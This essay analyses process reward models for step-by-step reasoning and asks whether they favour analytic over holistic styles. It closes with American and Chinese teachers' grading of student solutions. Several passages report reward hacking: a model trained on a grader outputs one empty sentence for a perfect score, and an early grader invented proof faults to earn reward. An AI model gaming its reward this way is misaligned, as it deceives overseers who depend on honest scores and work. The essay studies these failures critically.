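Little is known about who the labellers were. Lightman and colleagues thank the data-labelling company Scale but don't report the labellers' countries, languages or education. Applicants had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. Uesato and colleagues, who don't give countries either, admitted 21 of 91 candidates and later discarded the work of four. Candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions on which three of the researchers had all agreed. Both teams therefore selected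 people who shared their judgement of errors, so even if we knew every labeller's nationality, we could learn less from it about these labels than we could about answers to an unscreened survey.

The screening worked best on clear mistakes. In the training data of Uesato and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. (That figure is slightly flattering, because the researchers had removed inconsistent annotators using the same problems.) For solutions with the right final answer, the annotators had to say whether the reasoning was sound throughout. They agreed on 87%, which sounds similar, but Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance agreement, fell from 0.915 to 0.34:

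κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most of these solutions were sound, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would often have agreed. With κ at 0.34 and observed agreement at 0.87, that chance agreement comes to about 0.80. Uesato and colleagues explain that the mistake behind a wrong answer is usually clear-cut, while a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer can be subtle. One annotator rejected a solution because of a blank line before the answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

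Differences in style matter most between solutions that both reach the right answer, and annotators agreed least on these solutions. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K reached the right answer, because Lightman and colleagues mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers, which they expected to improve the grader most. The dataset therefore offers relatively few comparisons between two good ways of reasoning.

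### Labels from a model's own attempts

Labelling by hand is expensive, so researchers soon looked for automatic labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a second model, the completer, takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times:

value of a step = completions with the right answer / all completions from that step

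Suppose a solution to a geometry problem begins with an unusual but sound construction. The completer rarely uses this construction and finishes correctly in only 2 of 8 tries, so the step gets a "soft" label of 2/8 = 0.25. A model that had practised the construction might succeed in 7 of 8 tries, and the same step would then get 0.875. The labels differ only because the two completers are good at different things.

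*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration with the same feature. In a solution that goes wrong at step seven, the first four steps have a value of 0.25, the first six 0.5 and the first seven 0. Luo and colleagues treat the first six steps as correct because at least one completion from that point succeeded.

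The "hard" label for a step is 1 if any completion from it reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. It would give the unusual construction credit, but not reliably. If the completer's true success rate from that step is 25%, all eight tries will fail with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, and the sound step will be labelled wrong. At a success rate of 5%, that probability rises to 66%. Unfamiliar reasoning is therefore still at a disadvantage, though a smaller one.

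Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that labels depend on the completer's training. They compared automatic labels with human ones on 160 steps. When they removed the corresponding questions from the completer's training data, its labels matched the human labels much less closely. Larger completers also gave better labels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas soft labels, which record the share of successful completions, predict what a particular model will do next. That model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. In their experiments, PRMs trained on human labels located errors best, despite having the least data. To fix the problem, the team had another model check every step as well and kept a solution only if both methods put the error in the same place, which left about 40% of the data. The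 two methods seem more likely to disagree about an unusual step than a routine one, so the filter may remove some original reasoning along with the mistakes.

Whether any of this favours analytic reasoning depends on what the completer can easily continue, which none of these papers measures. One advantage of automatic labels over human ones is that a step a human labeller would find odd still gets full marks if the completer can use it.

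### From step scores to a single score

Training a PRM on these labels is straightforward. The model receives the question and the solution up to the current step, and predicts the probability r that the step is correct. With a label y of 1 or 0, the penalty for each prediction is

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a correct step, the penalty is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 1.61 for a prediction of 0.2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

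To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, since the product is the probability that every step is correct, if the scores are accurate and each takes the earlier steps as given. Wang and colleagues took the lowest score. The choice can change which solution wins:

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps at 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
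| 10 steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 10 steps at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the step scores penalises the second solution for its length, which Lightman and colleagues acknowledge as a slight bias. But the third solution scores higher than the first despite being more than three times as long. If a writer spells out a three-step argument in ten smaller steps, the product stays at 0.86 as long as each small step scores about 0.985. Splitting an argument into smaller steps therefore need not lower its score, whereas adding seven claims about the circumstances, each as uncertain as the first three, lowers it to 0.60.

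Taking the minimum step score removes the effect of length when steps are equally good, but the effect returns if the grader makes random errors. If the grader mistakenly gives one sound step in twenty a low score, a sound three-step solution has a 14% chance of getting at least one low score, and a sound ten-step solution has a 40% chance.

Lightman and colleagues also had to decide how to count neutral steps. If neutral counts as negative, every sentence that sets the scene lowers the total score. They counted neutral as positive, which did slightly better when step scores were multiplied, but they found only minor differences between the four combinations they tried.

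Zhang and colleagues recommend neither method for scores learned from completions. Each of these scores already estimates the chance of a correct ending from that point on, so the scores overlap and multiplying them makes no sense. The last score takes the whole solution into account.

Lightman and colleagues used their combined score only to select the best of many finished solutions, which doesn't change how a model reasons. Wang and colleagues also used their PRM to train a model, rewarding it at the end of every step, and this training can change its reasoning.

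### Four assumptions

Step-by-step grading procedures assume that reasoning divides into pieces, that a grader can judge each piece from what comes before it, that the order of the pieces matters, and that a contradiction is a mistake. Holistic and dialectical reasoning conflict with some of these assumptions more than others.

Splitting the second colleague's account of the student into steps is fairly easy, since it is already made of sentences and a program could put each on its own line. Deciding how much credit each step deserves is harder. "Her closest friend has changed schools" is true, but alone it makes no progress towards an explanation. It matters because chemistry got harder when she had nobody to work with. A grader that scores small pieces may rate every fact as neutral and miss the connections that make up the explanation. Larger pieces would keep those connections inside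 a single step.

Multiplying the scores for each piece, or taking the lowest, treats an explanation as failing if any one of its causes is wrong, although the causes work more like separate witnesses. Suppose lost sleep, the absent friend and the harder chemistry each have an independent 70% chance of being a real cause. The chance that all three are real is 0.7³, or 34%, but if the explanation needs only two of them, its chance of holding up is 78%. The first colleague's list of causes would have the same problem, as would any argument from accumulated evidence. The problem affects holistic reasoning more only if holistic thinkers use such arguments more often.

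The second assumption is harder on writers who reveal the point of a detail late. A story about the friend might look like a non sequitur until the paragraph about chemistry, and a standard PRM scores it before reaching that paragraph. This is a design choice, though. Zheng and colleagues describe BiPRM, which adds a second, right-to-left evaluation so that later steps can help assess earlier ones. Researchers wanted this for mathematics, which suggests that judging strictly from left to right is imperfect even there.

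The labels depend heavily on the order of the steps. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues deleted everything after it. Luo and colleagues find the error by repeated halving. If some completion from the middle of the solution succeeds, they look for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first. These methods work when each step depends on the ones before. In the account of the student, however, a doubtful remark about her friend doesn't make a later remark about her sleep any less sound. An explanation may also run in a loop, with late homework causing her to fall behind and falling behind making the homework later still. Such a loop of causes is logical, though a careless grader could mistake it for circular reasoning. GraphPRM, another method in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, represents reasoning as a graph of steps with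 learned dependencies.

People who reason dialectically seldom assert a statement and its exact denial, although contradiction looks like the point where their reasoning conflicts most with a grader's requirements. Someone who says that the mother's night work both helps and harms the family probably means that it pays the rent and costs the daughter sleep. A competent grader should accept this, though a poor one might reject it because the wording sounds contradictory. Mathematicians also use contradictions deliberately, to show that an assumption can't be true. The evidence that cultures differ in their tolerance of contradiction is also weak.

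### Why proof is a special case

A mathematician could reply that proofs have these properties in any culture. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) contains a short example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A. Line 1 assumes A, and line 2 assumes B. Line 3 restates A, citing line 1, and line 4 concludes that B implies A. Line 3 would have no support if it came first, and readers from any culture have to check the same dependencies.

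There is a strong case that mathematics, more than nationality, determines what these graders require. Norenzayan and colleagues found that Koreans judged abstract arguments as well as Americans did. Developers in China also use the step-by-step format, including Alibaba's Qwen team, and *Math-Shepherd* came partly from researchers at Peking University and DeepSeek. Their choice fits this view, but it is only weak evidence that the format is culturally neutral, because they built on the work of OpenAI and DeepMind and used many of the same problems.

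The reply addresses whether a conclusion follows, but not how much a writer must spell out. A proof for specialists omits steps that a proof for students includes, and both can be valid. The rule against needing pencil and paper sets one standard of detail, which suits labellers with limited time.

The reply also doesn't help in subjects that have no proofs, and similar criteria have already spread to some of them. *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several domains, requires a good step to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful, in nearly the same words as OpenAI's instructions. Under its criteria, a step is bad if verifying it takes extensive effort. The claim that the student lost heart after her friend left could be true and important and still fail that test. The criterion is reasonable for algebra, but here it would favour explanations built from easily checked facts.

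### Graders for steps and for whole proofs since 2025

A grader can also read a whole proof before scoring it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to give 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or omitted details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematical experts scored the first training examples. The grader then supplied the reward for training a second model to write proofs, and that model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

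This design drops two of the assumptions. Nobody has to fix the boundaries between steps in advance, and the grader can use the end of a proof to interpret its beginning. The proof must still be explicit, and this requirement may be stricter than before. The instructions require an "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow" solution, and a proof that cites a published result can't earn full marks unless it also proves that result. The grader must explain whether each key or doubtful step is accurate, so much of the old step-by-step inspection now happens in its written analysis.

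An early version had a loophole, because it could earn full reward for the right score while inventing faults in the proof. Shao and colleagues added a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the analyses, as this second grader measured it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They also trained the proof writer to assess its own work:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis)

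The reward is zero if the response doesn't follow the required format. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's own score and the grader's. For a proof the grader scores at 0.5, a model that rates itself at 0.5 and gives a perfect analysis earns 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If it rates itself at 1, it can earn at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50. The reward thus encourages the habit of searching one's own argument for faults. A Chinese company chose to reward this habit because it makes proofs better, regardless of how much the habit derives from Greek public debate.

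In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced the human experts entirely. The system generated many analyses of each proof and used the second grader to check the faults they reported. If the second grader confirmed none of them, the proof got a 1. In a formal proof language such as Lean, a program can instead guarantee that a proof is correct, but the writer has to put every inference into a form the program accepts.

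Step-level grading has continued alongside these methods. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as increasingly important in mathematics, with labelling that is increasingly automated. Developers have become more cautious about using PRMs as the main reward. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model can learn to exploit a PRM's systematic mistakes and score higher without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with programmed checks on each step, which need no step labels. These checks remove the influence of a labeller's taste, but they only work where someone can write a rule for what to check.

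Outside mathematics, it is often difficult to judge whether a step is correct. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that PRM research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can settle the matter. Its own grader, built for systems that look up documents while they reason, checks both whether a step follows and whether the retrieved passages support it. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step grading to laboratory protocols in biology. It judges each annotated step and, separately, the whole protocol, so the overall judgement can reflect faults in how the steps fit together.

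## What do step-by-step graders reward in practice?

A PRM may learn to reward features of its labelled steps that its developers did not intend it to reward. Researchers look for such features by editing a solution and checking whether its score changes, or by training a model on the scores and seeing what it learns to write. Most published tests use open PRMs for mathematics, particularly Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, both from Chinese developers.

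### Rewording and broken logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. They had GPT-4o edit the solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of these leave the reasoning intact, for example by changing "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together", or by putting a sentence's conclusion before its reason. The other four should lower the score, because they insert an unfounded assumption or separate the solution from the question it answers. The 7-billion-parameter versions of both PRMs then scored each solution from 0 to 1, before and after the edit.

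| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cut words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attach a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing and changes in wordiness moved the vast majority of individual scores by less than 0.1. Damaging the solutions had much less consistent effects. Adding an unfounded assumption lowered scores by an average of 0.78 with Qwen but only 0.15 with Skywork, and even with Qwen many scores barely moved. Some of these assumptions may be harmless, since a solution can state one and never use it. For solutions attached to a different question, the paper's text describes a large drop for Skywork and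 almost none for Qwen, which contradicts its table of averages, where Qwen has the larger drop.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen, whose scores collapsed when the numbers in the question changed, even though the solution was just as fluent as before.

The small changes in the top half of the table suggest little bias towards a particular phrasing. But rewording an answer doesn't change its cognitive style. The first colleague's answer about the student would still be a ranked list of separate causes after any of these four edits.

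### Extra steps and a different order

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) made larger changes. They added steps that restate or re-check earlier ones, reordered steps without putting any step before one it depends on, or inserted confident phrases such as "clearly". These changes weren't meant to affect whether a solution was right. They tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, after planting an error in about half of the original ones.

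Restatements raised the score by more than 10% for 48% of solutions with Qwen and 39% with a process reward model (PRM) from DeepSeek, but for only 12% with Skywork. Changing the order raised the score by that much for about 30% of solutions with Skywork and 33% with *Math-Shepherd*. Confident phrases did so for at most 14% of solutions with any PRM.

Simple arithmetic explains how restating can pay. If a grader averages its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the result by

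change = m / (k + m) × (average score of new steps − average score of old steps)

Suppose that a solution's six steps average 0.70 and the writer adds three restatements that score 0.95 each. The solution's average score rises by about 0.08, to 0.78, without any new reasoning. But restatements don't always score well. With *Math-Shepherd*, they lowered the average solution's score by 0.027.

The results for reordering steps look more like noise than a preference for one order. Reordering raised a third of the *Math-Shepherd* scores by more than 10%, but the average score rose by only 0.021, so many other scores must have fallen. The correlation between score and correctness also dropped from 0.38 to 0.23. Some of this sensitivity to order may be justified, because human checkers found that 11% of a sample of reordered solutions no longer made sense.

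Restatement is closer to explicitness in words than to the other three things the opening section separated. The second colleague could restate the links between the lost friend and the hard chemistry as easily as the first could restate the ranking.

### Training against a grader

To see what happens when a model learns from these scores, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. A PRM's score was the only reward. With the smallest Skywork PRM, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never got past 3–4%, which is about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write nothing but "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and a grader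 that looks for the worst step finds nothing to penalize. (The paper's headline, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, merges the two runs.)

The researchers then asked how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They took the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and had them reworded. The untrained model's solutions had averaged 0.246, the trained model's averaged 0.641, and the reworded ones averaged 0.472:

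share lost by rewording = (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the rest to content. The figure comes from a single PRM, and "style" here means whatever rewording removes. The other 57% doesn't represent better mathematics, given that the model got few problems right in training and Tiwari and colleagues describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed. If the PRM favoured solutions with more steps, or a particular way of attacking a problem, that preference would survive rewording and be counted as content. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether cognitive style contributed.

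A grader can ignore rewording in one test and reward style heavily in another, partly because an editor tries a single rewording, while training tries many and keeps the ones that raise the score. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and differences in wording spread their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, about what Tiwari and colleagues found when they rephrased solutions for the larger Skywork PRM. The highest of the eight scores will on average be 0.07 above the mean. Training makes that kind of wording more likely in the next eight answers, and these small advantages accumulate over hundreds of rounds.

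The training algorithm can also magnify small differences in score. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO, which in its standard form divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.52 and four score 0.48, the first four get +1 and the others get −1, the same as if the scores were 0.70 and 0.30. A small score gap caused by style could be magnified this way. Differences in quality can outweigh this effect, but only if the group contains both good and bad answers and the grader scores the good ones higher. A small model attempting AIME problems produces hardly any correct answers, so there was little except style to reinforce. A stronger model on easier problems would be a fairer test.

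Finally, training can lead to text that nobody would produce by rewording a normal solution, such as a single cheerful sentence. The editing tests therefore did not reveal this outcome.

### Plausible steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen PRM on *PRMBench*, a collection of solutions with planted errors (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025). The PRM accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct, although few whole solutions are, so a grader that learns from one step at a time does fairly well by approving anything plausible. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Qwen PRM, had already noticed that PRMs tolerate flawed reasoning when it ends in the right answer.

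The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, trains the grader on pairs of possible next steps, one good and one bad:

loss = −log σ(score of good step − score of bad step)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the good step's score rises further above the bad step's. With this method, the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69% to 47%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4% to 13%. A small model trained with the stricter grader did better at school arithmetic, solving 43% of problems compared with 31%, but slightly worse on two harder tests.

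The rejected correct steps matter most for the question of style, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report what kind of steps they were. Some may have been steps taken out of the usual order, because the researchers made extra bad examples by taking a later step from the same solution and presenting it as a bad choice at an earlier point. In their example, someone solving a quadratic equation writes down the root before doing the simplifications. The root is right, but the grader is trained to score it below the expected next step. A solver who sees the answer first and justifies it afterwards would therefore lose marks, whatever their culture.

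*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests error detection separately for six kinds of reasoning, including decomposition. One PRM, ReasonEval-7B, scored between 50 and 59 out of 100 on errors in splitting up a problem, and between 69 and 78 on errors in combining conclusions. The gap may reflect leniency towards decomposition, or it may reflect where the errors occur, since splitting errors come at about the third step on average and combining errors at about the seventh. The test also contains only flawed solutions, so it doesn't measure whether PRMs give extra credit for good decomposition. The six categories are inspired by Socrates, although the team works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba, which suggests that a grader's country of origin is a poor guide to the intellectual tradition behind it.

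### Familiar patterns

Over-crediting does not show whether PRMs favour one way of reasoning over another. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues report that PRMs tend to select answers with similar underlying patterns. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming, and the mathematical PRM was also good at picking programs. On one set of coding problems, it raised a model's success rate from 82.9% to 91.5%, while the programming PRM raised it to 89.0%.

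To compare patterns, they calculated how much each parameter of a reference model matters when that model processes a given answer, then measured how similar these profiles were across answers. Mathematical and programming answers that the PRMs selected had a similarity of 30.95, compared with 26.75 for unselected answers. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures. The difference may arise because correct answers resemble one another more than wrong ones do, or because the selected answers share a length or layout. The researchers name only one pattern, "rethinking", where a model goes back over its work, and they illustrate it with a single high-scoring example.

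A different result suggests that rethinking can make a PRM less reliable. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2026), Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues compared four ordinary mathematical models with three reasoning models, whose long traces are full of remarks like "Wait, let me check". At every step, the model wrote five possible continuations and the Qwen PRM chose one. For the ordinary models, accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of model and test, in one case from 40% to 55%. For the reasoning models, it fell in eight of nine combinations, each time by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 improved from 24% to 42% on olympiad problems.

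Dontsov and colleagues then examined the PRM's internal activity. They picked out 50 features that respond much more strongly to text from reasoning models and found that 40 of them track formatting, such as spacing, symbols and punctuation. But they chose these 50 from about 33,000 because they separate two kinds of text that look different on the page, and the study doesn't show that they determine the score. There is more direct evidence about the reward in the PRM's early layers. For reasoning models' text, a simple linear formula applied to the second layer accounted for more than 60% of the variation in scores, while for ordinary models' text the early layers predicted almost nothing. Shallow features may therefore have a large influence on how this PRM scores unfamiliar-looking traces.

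But the two groups of models differ more in manner than in method. The paper prints all seven models' attempts at the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. Six, including all three reasoning models, group the numbers into pairs that each make −1. The reasoning models' traces show more hesitation, check the result on smaller sums and try alternatives. The PRM may misscore these traces as a result, but they are no more holistic than the other models' traces.

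### One standard in seven languages

Training a PRM in several languages might seem to make it less dependent on one culture. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data from English into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. They trained PRMs on one language or on all seven, then used each PRM to choose among 64 solutions to each of 500 problems.

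When a Llama-based model wrote the solutions, the seven-language PRM chose a correct one 44.8% of the time, averaged over the seven languages. The rate was 43.6% for the English-only PRM and 43.3% for PRMs trained only on the language of the test. In Chinese, the Chinese-only PRM beat the English-only one by a point with two of the three models that wrote solutions and lost by two points with the third. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues also used the multilingual PRM as a training reward, and the Llama-based model's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 56.2% to 58.0% across 11 languages. In Chinese, it rose from 59.6% to 62.8%, but it reached 64.0% with a grader that judged only whole solutions.

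These results suggest that standards for a good mathematical step transfer well between languages, but they don't show that Chinese teachers would have set the same standards. The translated solutions have the same steps as the English originals, and the standards for a good step still come from the original datasets, so the seven-language PRM learned a single set of judgements. Testing for a cultural difference would require solutions that people wrote and labelled in Chinese from the start.

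### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compares analytic and holistic solutions that are equally correct. A small part of *PRMBench* comes closest, with 165 cases that test whether a grader accepts different correct solutions to the same problem. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 99.7 out of 100, Skywork's scored 93.2 and human judges scored 96.2. But a grader that approves everything would score 100, and one small model derived from DeepSeek R1 did score 100 despite getting 52.6 on the benchmark overall. A single model wrote all the alternative solutions, and *PRMBench* doesn't classify them by approach. The test also counts only whether the grader approves a step, so two steps that score 0.95 and 0.75 might both pass even though training would favour the first.

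A proper test would use problems that people can solve in several distinct ways. For example, Mia gives away half her marbles, then three more, and has seven left. How many did she start with?

| Approach | Solution |
|---|---|
| Algebraic | Let x be the number at the start. Then x/2 − 3 = 7, so x/2 = 10. Therefore x = 20. |
| Pictorial | Draw a bar for all the marbles and cut it in half. One half is the first gift, and the other is made up of the three she gave away next and the seven she kept. Each half is 10, so the whole bar is 20. |
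| Working backwards | She ends with seven. Before she gave away three, she had 10. Before she gave away half, she had twice that, which is 20. |
| By analogy | Imagine a walker who gets halfway, goes three miles further and has seven miles left. The halfway point is 10 miles from the end, so the walk is 20 miles. In the same way, Mia started with 20 marbles. |

All four solutions are correct and three sentences long, so a PRM would score the same number of steps in each. Researchers would need several hundred such problems, most of them harder, since a grader may give every solution full marks on a problem this easy. They would also need a version of the algebra in words ("half the number, less three, is seven"), because otherwise a preference for equations could be mistaken for a preference for analytic thinking.

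The four labels describe methods, not cognitive styles. Algebra applies a rule and the analogy depends on a relation between two situations, but the picture divides a whole into parts while keeping the whole in view. Independent readers from more than one country, who haven't seen the graders' scores, should therefore rate how much each solution relies on rules and categories, and how much on relations and the whole situation. Researchers would keep only the problems for which readers agreed that one solution was more analytic, another was more holistic, and the two were equally good.

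Each grader's estimated style gap is the analytic solution's score minus the holistic one's, averaged over all the problems. If the per-problem differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 400 problems give a standard error of 0.2/√400 = 0.01, precise enough to detect a gap of about 0.03. Each grader needs its own figure because the scores mean different things. For example, Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, while Qwen's is designed to locate the first error.

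Some additions would make the result easier to interpret. Planting the same arithmetic mistake in all four solutions would expose a grader that approves everything and show whether a grader misses errors more often in one style. Rewording each solution a few times would show how much scores vary for reasons other than approach. Researchers should also measure how probable each solution is according to the language model from which the PRM was built. Algebra is common in training data and analogies with walkers are rare, so an analogy might score lower just because it is unfamiliar. If equally familiar solutions still showed the gap, unfamiliarity would not explain it. Teachers from several countries could also mark the same solutions, which would provide a human comparison for each grader's gap.

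## Do teachers from different cultures score the same solution differently?

Jinfa Cai, a mathematics education researcher at the University of Delaware, gave American and Chinese teachers the same student work and compared their marks. His results are the closest thing to direct evidence that cultural convention affects how people grade written reasoning.

### Twenty teachers and 28 solutions

In *U.S. and Chinese Teachers' Cultural Values of Representations in Mathematics Education*, Cai (2006) interviewed 11 teachers from three American states and nine from Guiyang, in southwest China. Mathematics educators in each country had recommended them as outstanding. Each teacher scored 28 student solutions to seven problems and explained the marks. Every solution used a workable strategy and reached the right answer or a reasonable estimate. An educator rewrote the solutions clearly in both languages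 to keep presentation from influencing the marks. The scale ran from 0 (no understanding) to 4 (correct and complete understanding), with no guidance about pictures, algebra or layout.

The American teachers gave an average score of 3.47 and the Chinese teachers 3.09, but the difference depended on the kind of solution. Nearly all the teachers in both countries gave algebraic solutions top marks. They disagreed about one student's solution to the problem of how many blocks a 20-step staircase needs. The student drew the whole staircase and counted 210 blocks. Nine of the 11 American teachers gave this solution 4 and the other two gave it 3. Every Chinese teacher gave it 2 or 3.

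The Chinese teachers objected that drawing is inefficient, wouldn't work for larger numbers and doesn't reveal any pattern. One explained that solving the problem is only the first step, because students should learn methods they can use on other problems. Most of the Americans agreed that the drawing was slow and unsophisticated, but they gave it credit because it worked and showed the student's thinking.

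Another student added up the blocks in one long string: 1 + 2 = 3 + 3 = 6 + 4 = 10, and so on up to 210. Read literally, the string is wrong, because 1 + 2 does not equal 3 + 3. Eight American teachers gave it full marks, and one asked, "Isn't it the way we think?" No Chinese teacher gave it full marks. A third student estimated an average as "about 90" without calculating it, and the estimate was exactly right. Nine American teachers gave this 3 points, while the Chinese teachers gave it 0 or 2, and eight of them called guessing a bad habit on a problem like this.

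Exams explain some of the Chinese teachers' strictness. All of them mentioned the marking criteria of city or regional exams, one of them 11 times. They took off marks for missing units because exam markers would, and because they thought careful writing trains logical thinking. Another difference came from teachers' mathematical mistakes rather than from convention. A problem asked for a number of blocks that leaves one over when grouped in twos, threes or fours, and a student multiplied 2 × 3 × 4 and added 1 to get 25. The American teachers gave this solution a much lower score than the Chinese teachers did because four of the Americans didn't realise that 25 is a correct answer.

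### Country, training and experience

In *An Investigation of How Teachers Score Constructed-Response Mathematics Assessment Tasks*, Wang and Cai collected scores for the same 28 solutions from 274 teachers and trainees. Of these, 52 were American middle-school teachers. The rest came from a city in southwest China: 59 elementary teachers, 50 secondary teachers, 53 elementary trainees, and 60 secondary trainees. The Chinese elementary teachers are the fairest comparison for the Americans because both groups teach the mathematics in these problems.

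One of the problems concerns Angela, who sells 9, 3 and 6 hats in three weeks. How many must she sell in the fourth week to average 7? One student wrote an equation:

9 + 3 + 6 + x = 7 × 4, so x = 28 − 18 = 10

Another drew the hats and levelled them off at seven a week. The first week has two hats too many, the second is four short and the third is one short. Moving the two extra hats leaves a shortfall of three, so the fourth week needs its own seven plus three more, which makes 10. In symbols, the drawing amounts to

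(9 − 7) + (3 − 7) + (6 − 7) + (x − 7) = 0

which is the first equation rearranged. The two students therefore gave the same solution in different representations.

The table gives each group's average scores for these two solutions, for ten algebraic or arithmetic solutions, and for eight that Wang and Cai class as visual or concrete. For three of the Chinese groups, the averages for the ten solutions are calculated from the published scores. The last column is the difference between the averages for the ten solutions and the eight.

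| Teachers | Hats: equation | Hats: drawing | Ten symbolic solutions | Eight visual or concrete solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American middle-school | 3.77 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.58 | 0.04 |
| Chinese elementary | 3.73 | 3.17 | 3.60 | 2.91 | 0.69 |
| Chinese secondary | 3.48 | 2.90 | 3.40 | 2.76 | 0.64 |
| Chinese elementary trainees | 3.66 | 3.42 | 3.31 | 2.82 | 0.49 |
| Chinese secondary trainees | 3.70 | 3.33 | 3.31 | 2.68 | 0.63 |

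Experience mainly affected how generously the Chinese teachers scored. The elementary teachers, who knew this age group best, averaged 3.05 across all 28 solutions, compared with 2.73 to 2.80 for the other Chinese groups. But all four Chinese groups, including the trainees, preferred symbolic solutions by roughly half a point or more, while the Americans had almost no preference. On the hats problem alone, the practising Chinese teachers preferred the equation more strongly than the trainees did. Teaching may reinforce the preference, but one problem is weak evidence for that.

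General leniency can't explain the difference between the countries either. If the Americans were more lenient overall, they should also have scored the symbolic solutions higher than the Chinese elementary teachers did, and 3.60 out of 4 left some room for that.

American and Chinese elementary teachers' scores for the eight visual or concrete solutions differ by about d = 1.1, on the scale used earlier for the psychology experiments. Averaging eight scores inflates this figure by removing some of the noise, but the hats drawing alone gives about 0.9. Both are larger than most of the differences psychologists found in how people judge arguments or group words.

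But the teachers within each country didn't all agree. The Chinese elementary teachers' average marks for the visual solutions varied more than twice as much as the Americans'. In Cai's interviews, equal numbers of Chinese teachers gave the hats drawing a 2, a 3 and a 4, and some of those who gave it a 4 praised its creativity.

The gap may also be slightly exaggerated, because Wang and Cai chose types of solution on which the two countries differed. They left out one solution, based partly on a drawing, that the Americans scored only 0.18 higher than the Chinese elementary teachers did. But adding it to the eight barely changes the result. The gaps are then 0.11 for the Americans and 0.70 for the Chinese.

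A more serious weakness is that there were no American trainees and all the Chinese teachers came from one city. The larger study also isn't an independent replication. It used the same solutions as Cai's chapter, and the nine Chinese and 11 American teachers in its follow-up interviews were probably the same people as in that chapter.

### A preference in the unexpected direction

The Chinese teachers wanted general methods and exact notation, and they distrusted estimates. Cai writes that they saw the beauty of mathematics in its purity, generality and logic, while the Americans cared more about whether a method worked. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Western thinking were analytic and Eastern thinking holistic.

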